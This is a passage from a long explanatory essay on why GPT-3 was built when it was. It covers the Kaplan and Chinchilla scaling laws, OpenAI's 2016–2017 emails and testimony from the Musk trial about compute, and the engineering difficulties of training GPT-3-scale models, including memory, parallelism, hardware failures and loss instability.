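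Kaplan and colleagues' own equations implied that text would grow so slowly under this advice that the loss forecast from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that amount of text allowed. The two laws crossed at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. The forecast had to fail there or earlier. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but in May 2020 GPT-3 came within a factor of three of its compute, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A careful reader of the paper in early 2020 therefore had reason to expect the curve to bend at about the scale OpenAI was going to try.

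### Why the loss forecast did not predict few-shot learning

It did not bend. The GPT-3 paper fitted a curve to the models it trained, loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048. At GPT-3's compute,

loss = 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 = 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73 nats per token.

The formula from January gives 1.76. Training the largest model in that study for the standard length took about 14 petaflop/s-days, so the forecast held at roughly 270 times that compute.

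At Dynomight's figure of 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, the GPT-3 paper's curve gives a loss of 2.28 nats. GPT-3 used about 310 times as much compute and lowered the loss by about a quarter, to 1.73 nats. Gwern's essay describes the loss as having halved, but it compares 3.3 bits for GPT-2, which is 2.3 nats, with 1.73 nats for GPT-3. Baidu's curves had made halving the loss look hopeless, but halving it turned out to be unnecessary.

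GPT-3 was remarkable for few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the input. Nobody could have predicted this ability from the loss curve because, as with getting "he" and "she" right, too few tokens depend on it to change the curve visibly. Suppose that one token in 10,000 completes a pattern set up by earlier examples, and that a small model gives the right token a probability of 10% while a larger one gives it 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00022. The whole drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 2,500 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with a different random starting point changes the loss by about 0.02, some ninety times the contribution of the new ability.

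Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and they left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. After GPT-3 appeared, Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted its abilities quantitatively and answered "Not that I know of." OpenAI's forecasts of loss kept improving. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but it describes predicting only "some aspects" of the model's performance. Someone who had to approve GPT-3's budget in 2019 could have estimated its loss reasonably well but would have had to guess what the model could do.

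### How researchers received GPT-3

The reception of GPT-3 suggests that the scaling papers had not convinced the field. By Gwern's account, most researchers ignored GPT-3 or scoffed at it. OpenAI published the paper without a blog post, and it met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". In 2022, Gwern recalled people mocking the waste of training a model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks, and summed up the consensus with the title of a critical post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Half a year later, after people had spent months trying the model, the paper won a Best Paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along.

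Gwern advocates scaling and has a grievance against its critics, and neither essay measures how many people held each view. The critics also had a point, since the gains on standard tests were moderate. Gwern too thought those tests missed most of what was new. On this account, people were persuaded by using the model, which readers of the paper could not do at first.

Gwern's admission about the forecast is better evidence because it counts against Gwern's own argument. Gwern had read the scaling papers and wanted them to be right, but still expected the curves to start bending and thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Results from several large models released in 2019 and early 2020 had seemed to support that expectation. If a reader this sympathetic doubted the extrapolation, a sceptical research director with other uses for the money would have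 doubted it more. What OpenAI's staff believed is a separate question, and the evidence for it is their emails and testimony.

### The error in the budget rule

The loss kept falling with GPT-3, as predicted, but the advice on dividing a compute budget between model size and training text was wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected it and introduced Chinchilla. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways, and each time the best model size and the best amount of text both grew as compute raised to a power close to 0.5, so the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. One of the analyses used the same kind of formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019.

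| | Growth for 10 times the compute | Best use of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4× parameters, 1.9× tokens | 300 to 500 billion parameters, 100 to 170 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2× parameters, 3.2× tokens | about 50 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |

The range in the first row depends on how many tokens go into each update. GPT-3 was smaller than OpenAI's own rule recommended, but it was still three and a half times the size DeepMind's rule recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, was even further from DeepMind's rule, with 530 billion parameters trained on only 270 billion tokens. DeepMind's own Gopher was also too large for its training data, and Chinchilla later outperformed it on nearly the same compute.

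The correction also makes text look scarcer. The 400 billion tokens that OpenAI kept from Common Crawl were more than enough for GPT-3 under the old rule, but OpenAI would have needed over twice as many under the new one.

Researchers took two more years to work out why the first rule was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on a fixed schedule lasting about 130 billion tokens. A model tested partway through such a schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so short training runs seem less effective than they are.

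Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference between the two results to Kaplan's decision to leave out the word tables, which had also made the original curves so clean. One of the smaller networks in the 2020 study, with 2 layers of width 128, has about 0.39 million parameters without its word table and another 6.4 million in it. For a model of GPT-2's size, the table adds only 5%. The larger model is therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one without the tables, but about 230 times with them. Leaving out the tables also exaggerates the growth in compute, but by proportionally less, so model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The distortion shrinks as models get larger, but most of those in the 2020 study were small. When Pearce and Song simulated these conditions using Chinchilla's formula, they got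 exponents close to Kaplan's.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced the old rule by experiment and then corrected its three faults one at a time. The rule left out the compute used by the network's final layer, relied on a warm-up that was too long for small models, and used settings that nobody had tuned separately for each size. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's rule, a model with 10 million parameters should be trained on only about 200 million tokens, so its whole training would fall within the warm-up. With the three faults corrected, their results agreed with Chinchilla's. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had suspected of causing the discrepancy, was not essential to this agreement.

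These are all small procedural errors that a careful team made and its readers did not catch for two years. The mistake lasted that long partly because checking the rule properly took hundreds of training runs, and few groups had enough compute for them.

### Was the knowledge already public in 2017?

Baidu's paper is the best evidence for this claim. It was free to download, gave a formula, and said that simply enlarging data and models was "likely to predictably improve" accuracy. The claim is correct if scaling knowledge means knowing that a regular law exists.

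However, the paper had large gaps as a basis for a budget. Its curves showed the effect of more text, not more compute. They stopped at 300 million words, about a thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3, and all its language models were recurrent. Its finding that a better design doesn't change the slope may also be partly due to the billion-word collection, which consists of shuffled sentences. Kaplan and colleagues later found that LSTMs predict as well as Transformers near the start of a passage but fall behind further in. The Transformers' advantage would have little chance to appear in a collection of separate sentences.

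Other researchers did read the Baidu paper by Hestness and colleagues. Rosenfeld and colleagues built on it, and Kaplan and colleagues called it and a follow-up perhaps the closest work to theirs. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 Baidu paper on speech recognition for power-law gains from more data. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later guided the scaling project at OpenAI. But Baidu's own follow-up used the curves to argue for better chips, and nobody published an attempt to build the language model it described.

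The objection is right that few people took the 2017 paper as a reason to spend money, but this does not show that its readers were foolish. They knew that extra data helped least in language, and they had no evidence that a lower loss would be very useful outside speech recognition and translation. Some may have wanted to try but lacked the chips or the engineers, which would not be apparent from their papers. The difference between 2017 and 2020 was partly better knowledge of scaling and partly conviction, and the cool reception of GPT-3 suggests that the better knowledge did not convince most of the field.

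An exact scaling law was not necessary either. OpenAI divided GPT-3's compute badly between model size and training data, and the model still learned tasks from a few examples. The scaling papers only had to give OpenAI a reason to believe that the loss would keep falling as compute grew another few hundredfold. The best published reason came with a warning that the trend might break at about that point.

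## What OpenAI's emails, testimony and interviews say

OpenAI committed itself to GPT-3 before anyone could show that such a model would be useful. Its published papers don't explain why, but emails, interviews and court testimony partly do. Much of this material is public because Elon Musk sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, for turning a charity into a business. Musk had helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and had paid for much of its early work. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and Musk lost, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

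OpenAI's defence was that its research needed more computing power than donations could buy, so the defendants had a reason to say that compute was short. Brockman also had a personal financial interest. Local News Matters, a news site that covered the trial, put his stake in the for-profit company at close to $30 billion and quoted a 2017 entry in his journal: "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" The emails from 2016 and 2017 are better evidence, because nobody wrote them with this lawsuit in mind. But OpenAI chose many of the published ones and blacked out parts of them. The most informative ones also come from a scientist explaining to a donor why he needs more money.

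### From missing ideas to missing hardware

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Elon Musk complained to Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who led much of its research, that the field was taking too long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever replied, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas" (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

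By June 2017 Sutskever had almost reversed this. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he said, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up any one of them, so a university group could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, which made it possible to run one a hundred times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever now wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months. On this account, compute became the main shortage at OpenAI partly because engineers had found a way to use many processors on one experiment. A few years earlier, extra processors would have been much less useful for training a single large model, even to researchers who strongly believed in scale.

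A month later he wrote that hardware limits which ideas researchers can try, because breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, he argued, researchers struggle to keep the details in their heads and improve the method, and if it takes less, they train a bigger model. The computing a laboratory can do in about ten days therefore limits the breakthroughs it is likely to make. He called this "a statement about human psychology more than about AI." He expected researchers with enough hardware to find the right algorithms, much as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would make discoveries.

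OpenAI had 600 graphics processors at the time. If they were as fast as the ones Google had used for its 2016 translation system, and worked at a third of their peak speed, then in ten days they could perform

600 × (8.5 × 10¹²) × 0.33 × 864,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about one and a half times Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. Using all 600 processors on one model would have been difficult, but Sutskever noted that Facebook had recently trained an image classifier efficiently on 256, and 256 would have provided about 6 × 10²⁰. By his own rule, a model like GPT-2 was therefore roughly within OpenAI's reach in the summer of 2017, but GPT-3 was not. He asked for 5,000 processors, which would cost up to $12 million plus $5–6 million to run over the next year, and training GPT-3 would have taken all of them about 260 days.

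Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year after that. He thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any task) would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. That limit is more than 800 times the purchase he was proposing. But in the same email he also listed several missing ideas, including how a system could use what it learns about one thing to learn another, and named the number of "smart people trying out ideas" as the current bottleneck. He planned to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

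Language hardly figures in these plans. Google researchers published the Transformer in the same month as the June email, yet neither email, as released, mentions it or proposes a large language model. Sutskever expected the crucial algorithm to come from programs competing with one another in simulated worlds. He mentioned "convincing chatbots" only in a list of things he expected within three years, which also included completely solved robotics. By July 2020 robotics was far from solved, while GPT-3 could at least hold a conversation. He was right that much bigger computers would matter, but he expected them to matter first in areas other than language.

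### What the Dota bots showed

OpenAI traces its belief in compute to its work on the team video game Dota 2. Brockman told the story in 2025 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, began by training a small program on 16 processor cores. It felt to Brockman as if they doubled the number every week, and each time the program became twice as good. Everyone kept waiting for the gains to run out. He gave nearly the same account in court, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. He also told Collison that OpenAI's staff noticed that scale works without having set out to prove it.

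Older records broadly support Brockman's account of the cores. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a Y Combinator podcast from November 2017, he said the work had begun in late December 2016, and Sidor said a colleague spent about three months programming a bot by hand before anyone tried machine learning. That would date the 16 cores to around the end of March 2017. On 12 June Sutskever reported more than 1,000 cores per experiment, which requires six doublings in about ten weeks. OpenAI Five, which played the full five-a-side game in 2018, used 128,000 cores, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. That requires seven more doublings. At one a week, they would have been complete by the end of July 2017, so Brockman's weekly doubling can describe only the early months.

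His claim that performance doubled too is harder to assess. In the 2017 podcast he described a scoreboard on the office wall that showed the best bot's rating rising in an almost straight line from week to week. He said the improvement sometimes came from training the same experiment for longer, but a lot of it came from a new idea, a tweak, or removing an unneeded component. The later versions of the story mention only the cores.

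The cores also served a different purpose from the computers behind GPT-3. Sutskever described the networks as "extremely small", and most of the added capacity let the networks play more games. The team learned that a simple method kept improving with more experience, but learned nothing about text or networks with billions of parameters.

OpenAI's people disagree slightly about when they drew the lesson. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a statement whose signatories include Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, says they realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Altman testified that the lesson followed the bot's success against top players in the August 2017 competition (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The emails suggest a date in between, because Sutskever was asking for ten times the processors by 12 June. In July he estimated that the hardware would cost under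 $10 billion in total, which is less than the statement's figure. That figure might be larger because it includes salaries and electricity, or because it was influenced by what AI cost by 2024.

Whatever its exact date, the compute shortage was real. Musk's own lawyers wrote in a court filing that OpenAI needed more compute for Dota in 2017, and according to PC Gamer he telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to get it at a discount. The lawyers meant to show how much Musk had helped, but the admission was also useful to the other side. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was not a defendant, gave similar testimony even though he also accused Altman of dishonesty. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a report on his appearance, quotes him as saying that the brain-sized computer OpenAI wanted would cost "a lot of dollars".

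### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, who guided OpenAI's scaling work and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, described how he came to the same belief in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. His first job in AI, at Baidu, was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and processors. He tried adding layers and data and training for longer, and saw very consistent improvements. He pointed out that an academic researcher would have been under pressure to come up with something clever and new. Amodei assumed that the pattern applied only to speech until, shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn." Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the pattern again in other areas, including Dota and robotics.

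He then wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In the 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he summarised it as saying that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must also be broad
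4. how long the model trains
5. an objective that can go on being useful at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down

The last two items on the list are themselves techniques that people had to discover. The list, at least as he recalls it, also leaves out the design of the network. Yet in 2023 Amodei said that with an LSTM "the slope would be different", because a network that can't look far back in the text has trouble representing some things. So the hypothesis assumes a suitable design. That assumption was reasonable once the Transformer became public in June 2017, but in 2014 it would have hidden a large part of the problem.

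Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, published in March 2019. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. OpenAI's Dota project had already produced a small example. An engineer who had watched more than a thousand hours of the game wrote a bot by hand and worked on it until he thought he couldn't improve it much further. A learning program beat that bot after a week or two of engineering.

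However, Sutton was writing in "The Bitter Lesson" about which kinds of method win over decades. He didn't list what a particular model needs or suggest scaling text prediction, so a research director could have agreed with all of the essay in 2019 and still have turned down GPT-3. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as unconvinced by large language models.

Amodei's account of when he wrote his document is inconsistent. He says he already held the hypothesis in 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may be thinking of the version that existed inside OpenAI, since he remembers Alec Radford, GPT-1's lead researcher, working on it in 2017. He also places Sutton's essay "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better than 2018. The date matters because if he wrote the document in 2017, he had generalised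 from speech and games before seeing what a Transformer could do with text, whereas in 2018 he would have had GPT-1's results. On either date, the document came before GPT-2 and OpenAI's scaling law.

### How the belief reached language

Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well as the best purpose-built systems. Brockman told the Y Combinator podcast in 2017 that this ability disappeared in a slightly smaller model. He said OpenAI didn't know what a slightly larger model would do "because we can't run those models yet."

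Brockman's statement is the clearest sign that somebody at OpenAI already connected scale with surprising abilities in language. He made it in public at the time, so hindsight can't have influenced it. It is less convincing as a statement about hardware, because Google had trained its much larger translation network on 96 graphics processors the year before, and OpenAI had several hundred. Perhaps the software wasn't ready, or other projects were using the machines. Either way, OpenAI was running its largest experiments on a game while one of its founders could name an obvious text experiment that nobody there had done.

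GPT-1 convinced Amodei that a good language model was "sort of halfway to everywhere", because researchers could adapt it to many other tasks with a little further training. But GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of literary text, about a billion words long. By his account, models trained on such collections got better at predicting that kind of writing without getting much better at anything else. GPT-2 learned from all sorts of web pages, and he says the models began to generalise then. He remembers giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

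GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters and about seven times as much text, so comparing the two models can't show how much of the improvement came from variety. Amodei's explanation is still plausible, partly because his team also tested the models on kinds of text they had not trained on. If he is right, the field's standard collections were unsuitable mainly because they lacked variety, not because of their size. Anyone could have fixed that, since Common Crawl had been free to download for years and the idea of using all kinds of text is simple, which makes this a case of missing method insight.

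The house-price test also matters because it was an early form of the few-shot learning that made GPT-3 remarkable, and OpenAI's researchers could see it for themselves while most other people had to rely on papers.

Even so, Amodei was far from certain. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, "this was a 50/50 thing". He seems to have meant the chance that scaling would lead to something like human-level AI, so he may have been more confident that the next model would be better than the last. Even odds can justify spending $49 million, Cottier's estimate of the cost of GPT-3 and its preliminary work, if success would be worth more than $98 million. Amodei still had doubts after GPT-3. In 2020 he expected further scaling to work but wondered whether adding learning from rewards would be more efficient.

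OpenAI's staff also didn't know whether anyone would pay for the result. Brockman told Collison that after GPT-3 they needed a product to keep raising money, and that they wrote down about a hundred ideas without finding a convincing one. They decided to let other companies send text to the model and pay for its replies. Brockman said the plan "felt totally doomed", and when someone said they couldn't imagine anyone paying for samples from the model, he thought they might be right. He remembers that the first paying customer was a text adventure game.

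OpenAI's conviction was unusual because it didn't depend on expected revenue. Its leaders expected larger models to be steps towards AGI, and on that view a model could be worth building even if it never earned anything. OpenAI had no business case, so its example wouldn't have satisfied a company that wanted one first.

Sutskever has since given his own explanations of the delay. In the 2020 remark that Gwern quotes, he called conviction the missing piece in the history of neural networks. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in February 2016, when he thought the missing piece was ideas. He may have changed his mind, having seen a lot of evidence in between, but he made the later remark after his bet had succeeded. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research was becoming decisive again.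 By then he ran a start-up with far less computing power than OpenAI, so this view also suited him. His dates fit the field better than they fit OpenAI, where he had been asking for thousands of processors since 2017.

*The Scaling Era* (2025), an oral history by Patel and Gavin Leech, isn't independent evidence on these questions because it draws on Patel's own interviews, including the 2023 conversation with Amodei.

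### Belief, then money, then compute

On the night in August 2017 when the Dota bot beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches, Musk wrote to the others that it was time for OpenAI's next step. For about six weeks the founders discussed how to raise the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars they thought they needed. Brockman testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, that they considered a for-profit subsidiary, a merger with Musk's car company Tesla and issuing a cryptocurrency. They couldn't agree, mainly because Musk wanted control. He stopped his regular donations and left the board in February 2018. That December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they should raise "billions per year immediately or forget it."

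The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, twenty months after Sutskever had asked for 5,000 processors, and Microsoft began investing that year. At the trial, Musk's lawyer suggested that OpenAI could have kept raising money as a charity, since Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Both sides accepted that the research required a great deal of money, but they disagreed about where it could have come from.

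However, OpenAI's computing budget in 2017 was already comparable to what GPT-3 would later cost. Brockman testified that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That is two and a half times Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run, and about three fifths of his estimate for the whole project. A dollar bought less computing in 2017 than in 2020, so the same sum would not have paid for GPT-3. It could very probably have paid for a model of GPT-2's size, if anyone at OpenAI had known how to build one and had given it priority over the Dota project.

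Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called an early predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job". Brockman was Musk's opponent and told the story to show that Musk was unfit to run the company. Musk had readily agreed when Sutskever asked for more processors, so if Brockman's account is true, OpenAI's most important donor believed in compute but saw little promise in the language models.

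More money in 2017 would therefore probably have gone first to games and robotics, the two projects for which Sutskever promised results when he asked for it. It would still have helped later, because the processors would have been in place when GPT-1 appeared in June 2018. OpenAI clearly believed in the general value of compute before it raised the money, and it raised the money before it had the cluster on which it trained GPT-3. Its belief in language models grew later, through 2018 and 2019, while the founders were still looking for funding. Until they found it, language research competed with Dota for the processors OpenAI already had.

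## What training records show about engineering

A cluster alone was not enough to train GPT-3. The model doesn't fit on a single chip, so OpenAI's engineers had to split it across many chips and keep them working in step. The earliest entry in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logs, dates from 2021, after GPT-3 was trained, so the best evidence on how hard the work was comes from teams that later tried to match it.

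### Fitting the model into memory

*ZeRO*, a 2019 paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft, adds up what a training program has to store. The usual method does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each and which chips process quickly. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter, because rounding would otherwise erase many of the small changes made to the parameters during training.

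| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its latest correction (the gradient), in 16 bits | 2 |
| A more exact copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages that steer the updates, in 32 bits | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

For GPT-3 this comes to

175 × 10⁹ parameters × 16 bytes = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.8 terabytes.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each. Just storing these numbers would have filled 88 chips.

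The chips also need room for intermediate results, which take up roughly 60 gigabytes when GPT-2 processes 32 passages of about a thousand tokens at once. A program can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which cuts the memory needed to about 8 gigabytes but adds about a third to the arithmetic. Rajbhandari and colleagues also saw programs run out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because the free space was scattered in fragments. On these chips, ordinary software failed with models above 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has.

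### Dividing the work

The simplest way to use many chips is *data parallelism*. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and after each step the chips average their gradients. This works well until the model is too large to fit on one chip.

*Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrix multiplications. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, worked out an economical way to do this at Nvidia. Part of each Transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, bends every resulting number with a fixed curve called GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Two chips can each take half the columns of A and the matching rows of B, because

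GeLU(XA)B = GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂.

Dividing the first weight matrix, A, by columns lets the chips work separately until the final addition. If they divided A by rows, each chip would have only partial sums after the first multiplication, and the chips would have to add these together before applying the activation function. Even with the division by columns, the chips must combine results four times per layer, twice while making predictions and twice while calculating corrections to the weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so that makes 384 exchanges for every batch of text.

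Chips exchange results much faster within a server than between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, each chip ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

*Pipeline parallelism* needs less communication. Each server takes a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. The later servers have nothing to do at the start of each update, and the earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages and m small batches per update,

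idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ m.

With 8 stages and 8 batches the ratio is 7/8, so the chips are idle for nearly half the total time. With 64 batches the ratio falls to 11%. But more batches mean more text per update, and a model learns less efficiently when each update uses too much text. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing had this problem in 2022 on a cluster whose processors had little memory. They needed so many stages, and therefore so many passages per update (up to 12,000), that the model learned badly.

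The method in *ZeRO* removes duplication from data parallelism. A thousand chips don't need a thousand copies of the running averages, so each chip keeps a slice. The chips can share out the gradients and the parameters in the same way, fetching the parameters from one another when they need them. For GPT-3 on 1,024 chips, the saving would be:

| What the chips share out | Memory needed on each chip |
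|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 GB |
| Exact copies and running averages | 702 GB |
| Those and the gradients | 352 GB |
| Those, the gradients and the parameters | 2.7 GB |

Dividing the parameters among the chips as well increases communication by 50%, and Microsoft's first version of the software didn't include it. A developer could still have fitted GPT-3 in memory by also splitting each layer across the 16 chips of one server, which reduces the memory needed to about 24 gigabytes per chip.

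Combining these methods well is a separate problem. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, measured speeds for a model of GPT-3's size on Nvidia's newer A100 chips. With full ZeRO sharding alone, doubling the chips from 768 to 1,536 left the estimated training time at 74 days, because each chip had half as much to compute between exchanges and ran at half the speed. With tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together, the same doubling cut the estimate from 43 days to 23. Most of the team worked at Nvidia and were comparing their own method with a rival, which they noted might scale better if combined with tensor parallelism. A poor choice among their own combinations could also halve the speed.

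### The share of peak speed

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It determines how long a run takes:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second. The table applies the formula to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, using 1,024 A100s at an invented price of $2 per chip per hour.

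| Utilisation | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 228 days | $11.2 million |
| 20% | 57 days | $2.8 million |
| 34% | 34 days | $1.7 million |
| 50% | 23 days | $1.1 million |

A team that could reach only 5% would have needed almost seven times as much money as a team that reached 34%. It would have seemed short of compute, although better software could have solved its problem.

The third row matches the estimate by Narayanan and colleagues. They reported 45% utilisation because they included the arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, which is a quarter of the total. The 34% figure excludes it. The Tsinghua group published both measures for its own model, 43.3% with the repeated arithmetic and 32.5% without it.

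### Broken machines

Meta trained OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, on 992 A100 GPUs from November 2021 to January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 machines in two months. For each manual restart, the team stopped the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times, for a total of nearly two restarts a day.

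*OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates that 52% to 59% of the time was productive. At the speed Meta reported, the computation would have taken 33 or 34 days, but the run lasted 56 or 63 days, depending on how one counts. Stoppages and repeated work therefore took up three to four weeks. The true loss was probably somewhat smaller, because Meta reported its highest speed and the average must have been lower.

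BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that volunteers and the company Hugging Face trained on a French public supercomputer, lost much less this way. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports one or two chip failures a week among about 400 chips. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each crash lost them about an hour and a half of work on average, which added up to less than two days over three and a half months. They also had 32 spare chips and had automated most of the recovery. Several other faults, including a bug in the PyTorch software and a full disk, stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours each.

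### Loss that would not stay down

Hardware failures at least look like failures. The jumps in loss that can ruin a large run happen while every machine works normally.

The number format was a frequent cause of unstable training. FP16, a standard 16-bit format, cannot hold a number above 65,504. Multiplying 260 by 260 exceeds that limit, and a large network produces many products of that size. Before training BLOOM, its team spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16 and failed completely. They then switched to BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but is less precise. The lost precision does little harm because later updates correct small errors in earlier ones. The team also added a step that rescales the numbers representing each word as they enter the network. sam.onl (2026), the slides for a talk on large training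 runs, lists frequent loss spikes for BLOOM, but the team reported that the 104-billion model had most of the trouble and that the final run was surprisingly smooth.

Meta kept FP16 and dealt with problems as they came. When the loss diverged, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They learned to pick checkpoints after which the numbers in the network's last layer shrank instead of continuing to grow. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on each update from 1.0 to 0.3. Some experiments failed. For example, progress soon stalled when they switched to a simpler update rule. They had already left out parts of the training text that made a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model unstable.

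The Tsinghua group had the hardest time. Its model, GLM-130B, has 130 billion parameters and learned from English and Chinese text. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, describe more than 30 failed trials and months spent finding the causes. They traced the instability to three places:

- Numbers in the deeper layers grew too large. A recently published way of rescaling them, DeepNorm, kept them within bounds.
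- The scores with which the network compares tokens outgrew FP16. Calculating that one step in 32 bits solved the problem.
- The gradients for the table that turns tokens into numbers were sometimes thousands of times larger than those elsewhere. Multiplying them by 0.1 removed most of the remaining jumps.

The last remedy takes one line of code. The final run still diverged three times, and each time it helped to shrink those gradients further. Lowering the learning rate or skipping the text that preceded a jump worked only sometimes.

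Zeng and colleagues list "Manual Adjusting" as the stabilisation method for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, as they do for OPT. So Google, despite having far more experience of large clusters, also relied on people intervening during the run.

### Faults that appear only at scale

Some apparent instability came from ordinary programming mistakes. One GLM trial diverged after a week because stages of the pipeline had shuffled the text differently, so the program was checking its predictions against the wrong tokens. The engineers couldn't distinguish this mistake from a number that had grown too large by looking at the loss alone. On another cluster, the program wouldn't start on more than 2,000 machines until they changed the operating system's network settings. Checkpoints also didn't restore properly, because the program hadn't saved its place in the shuffled text.

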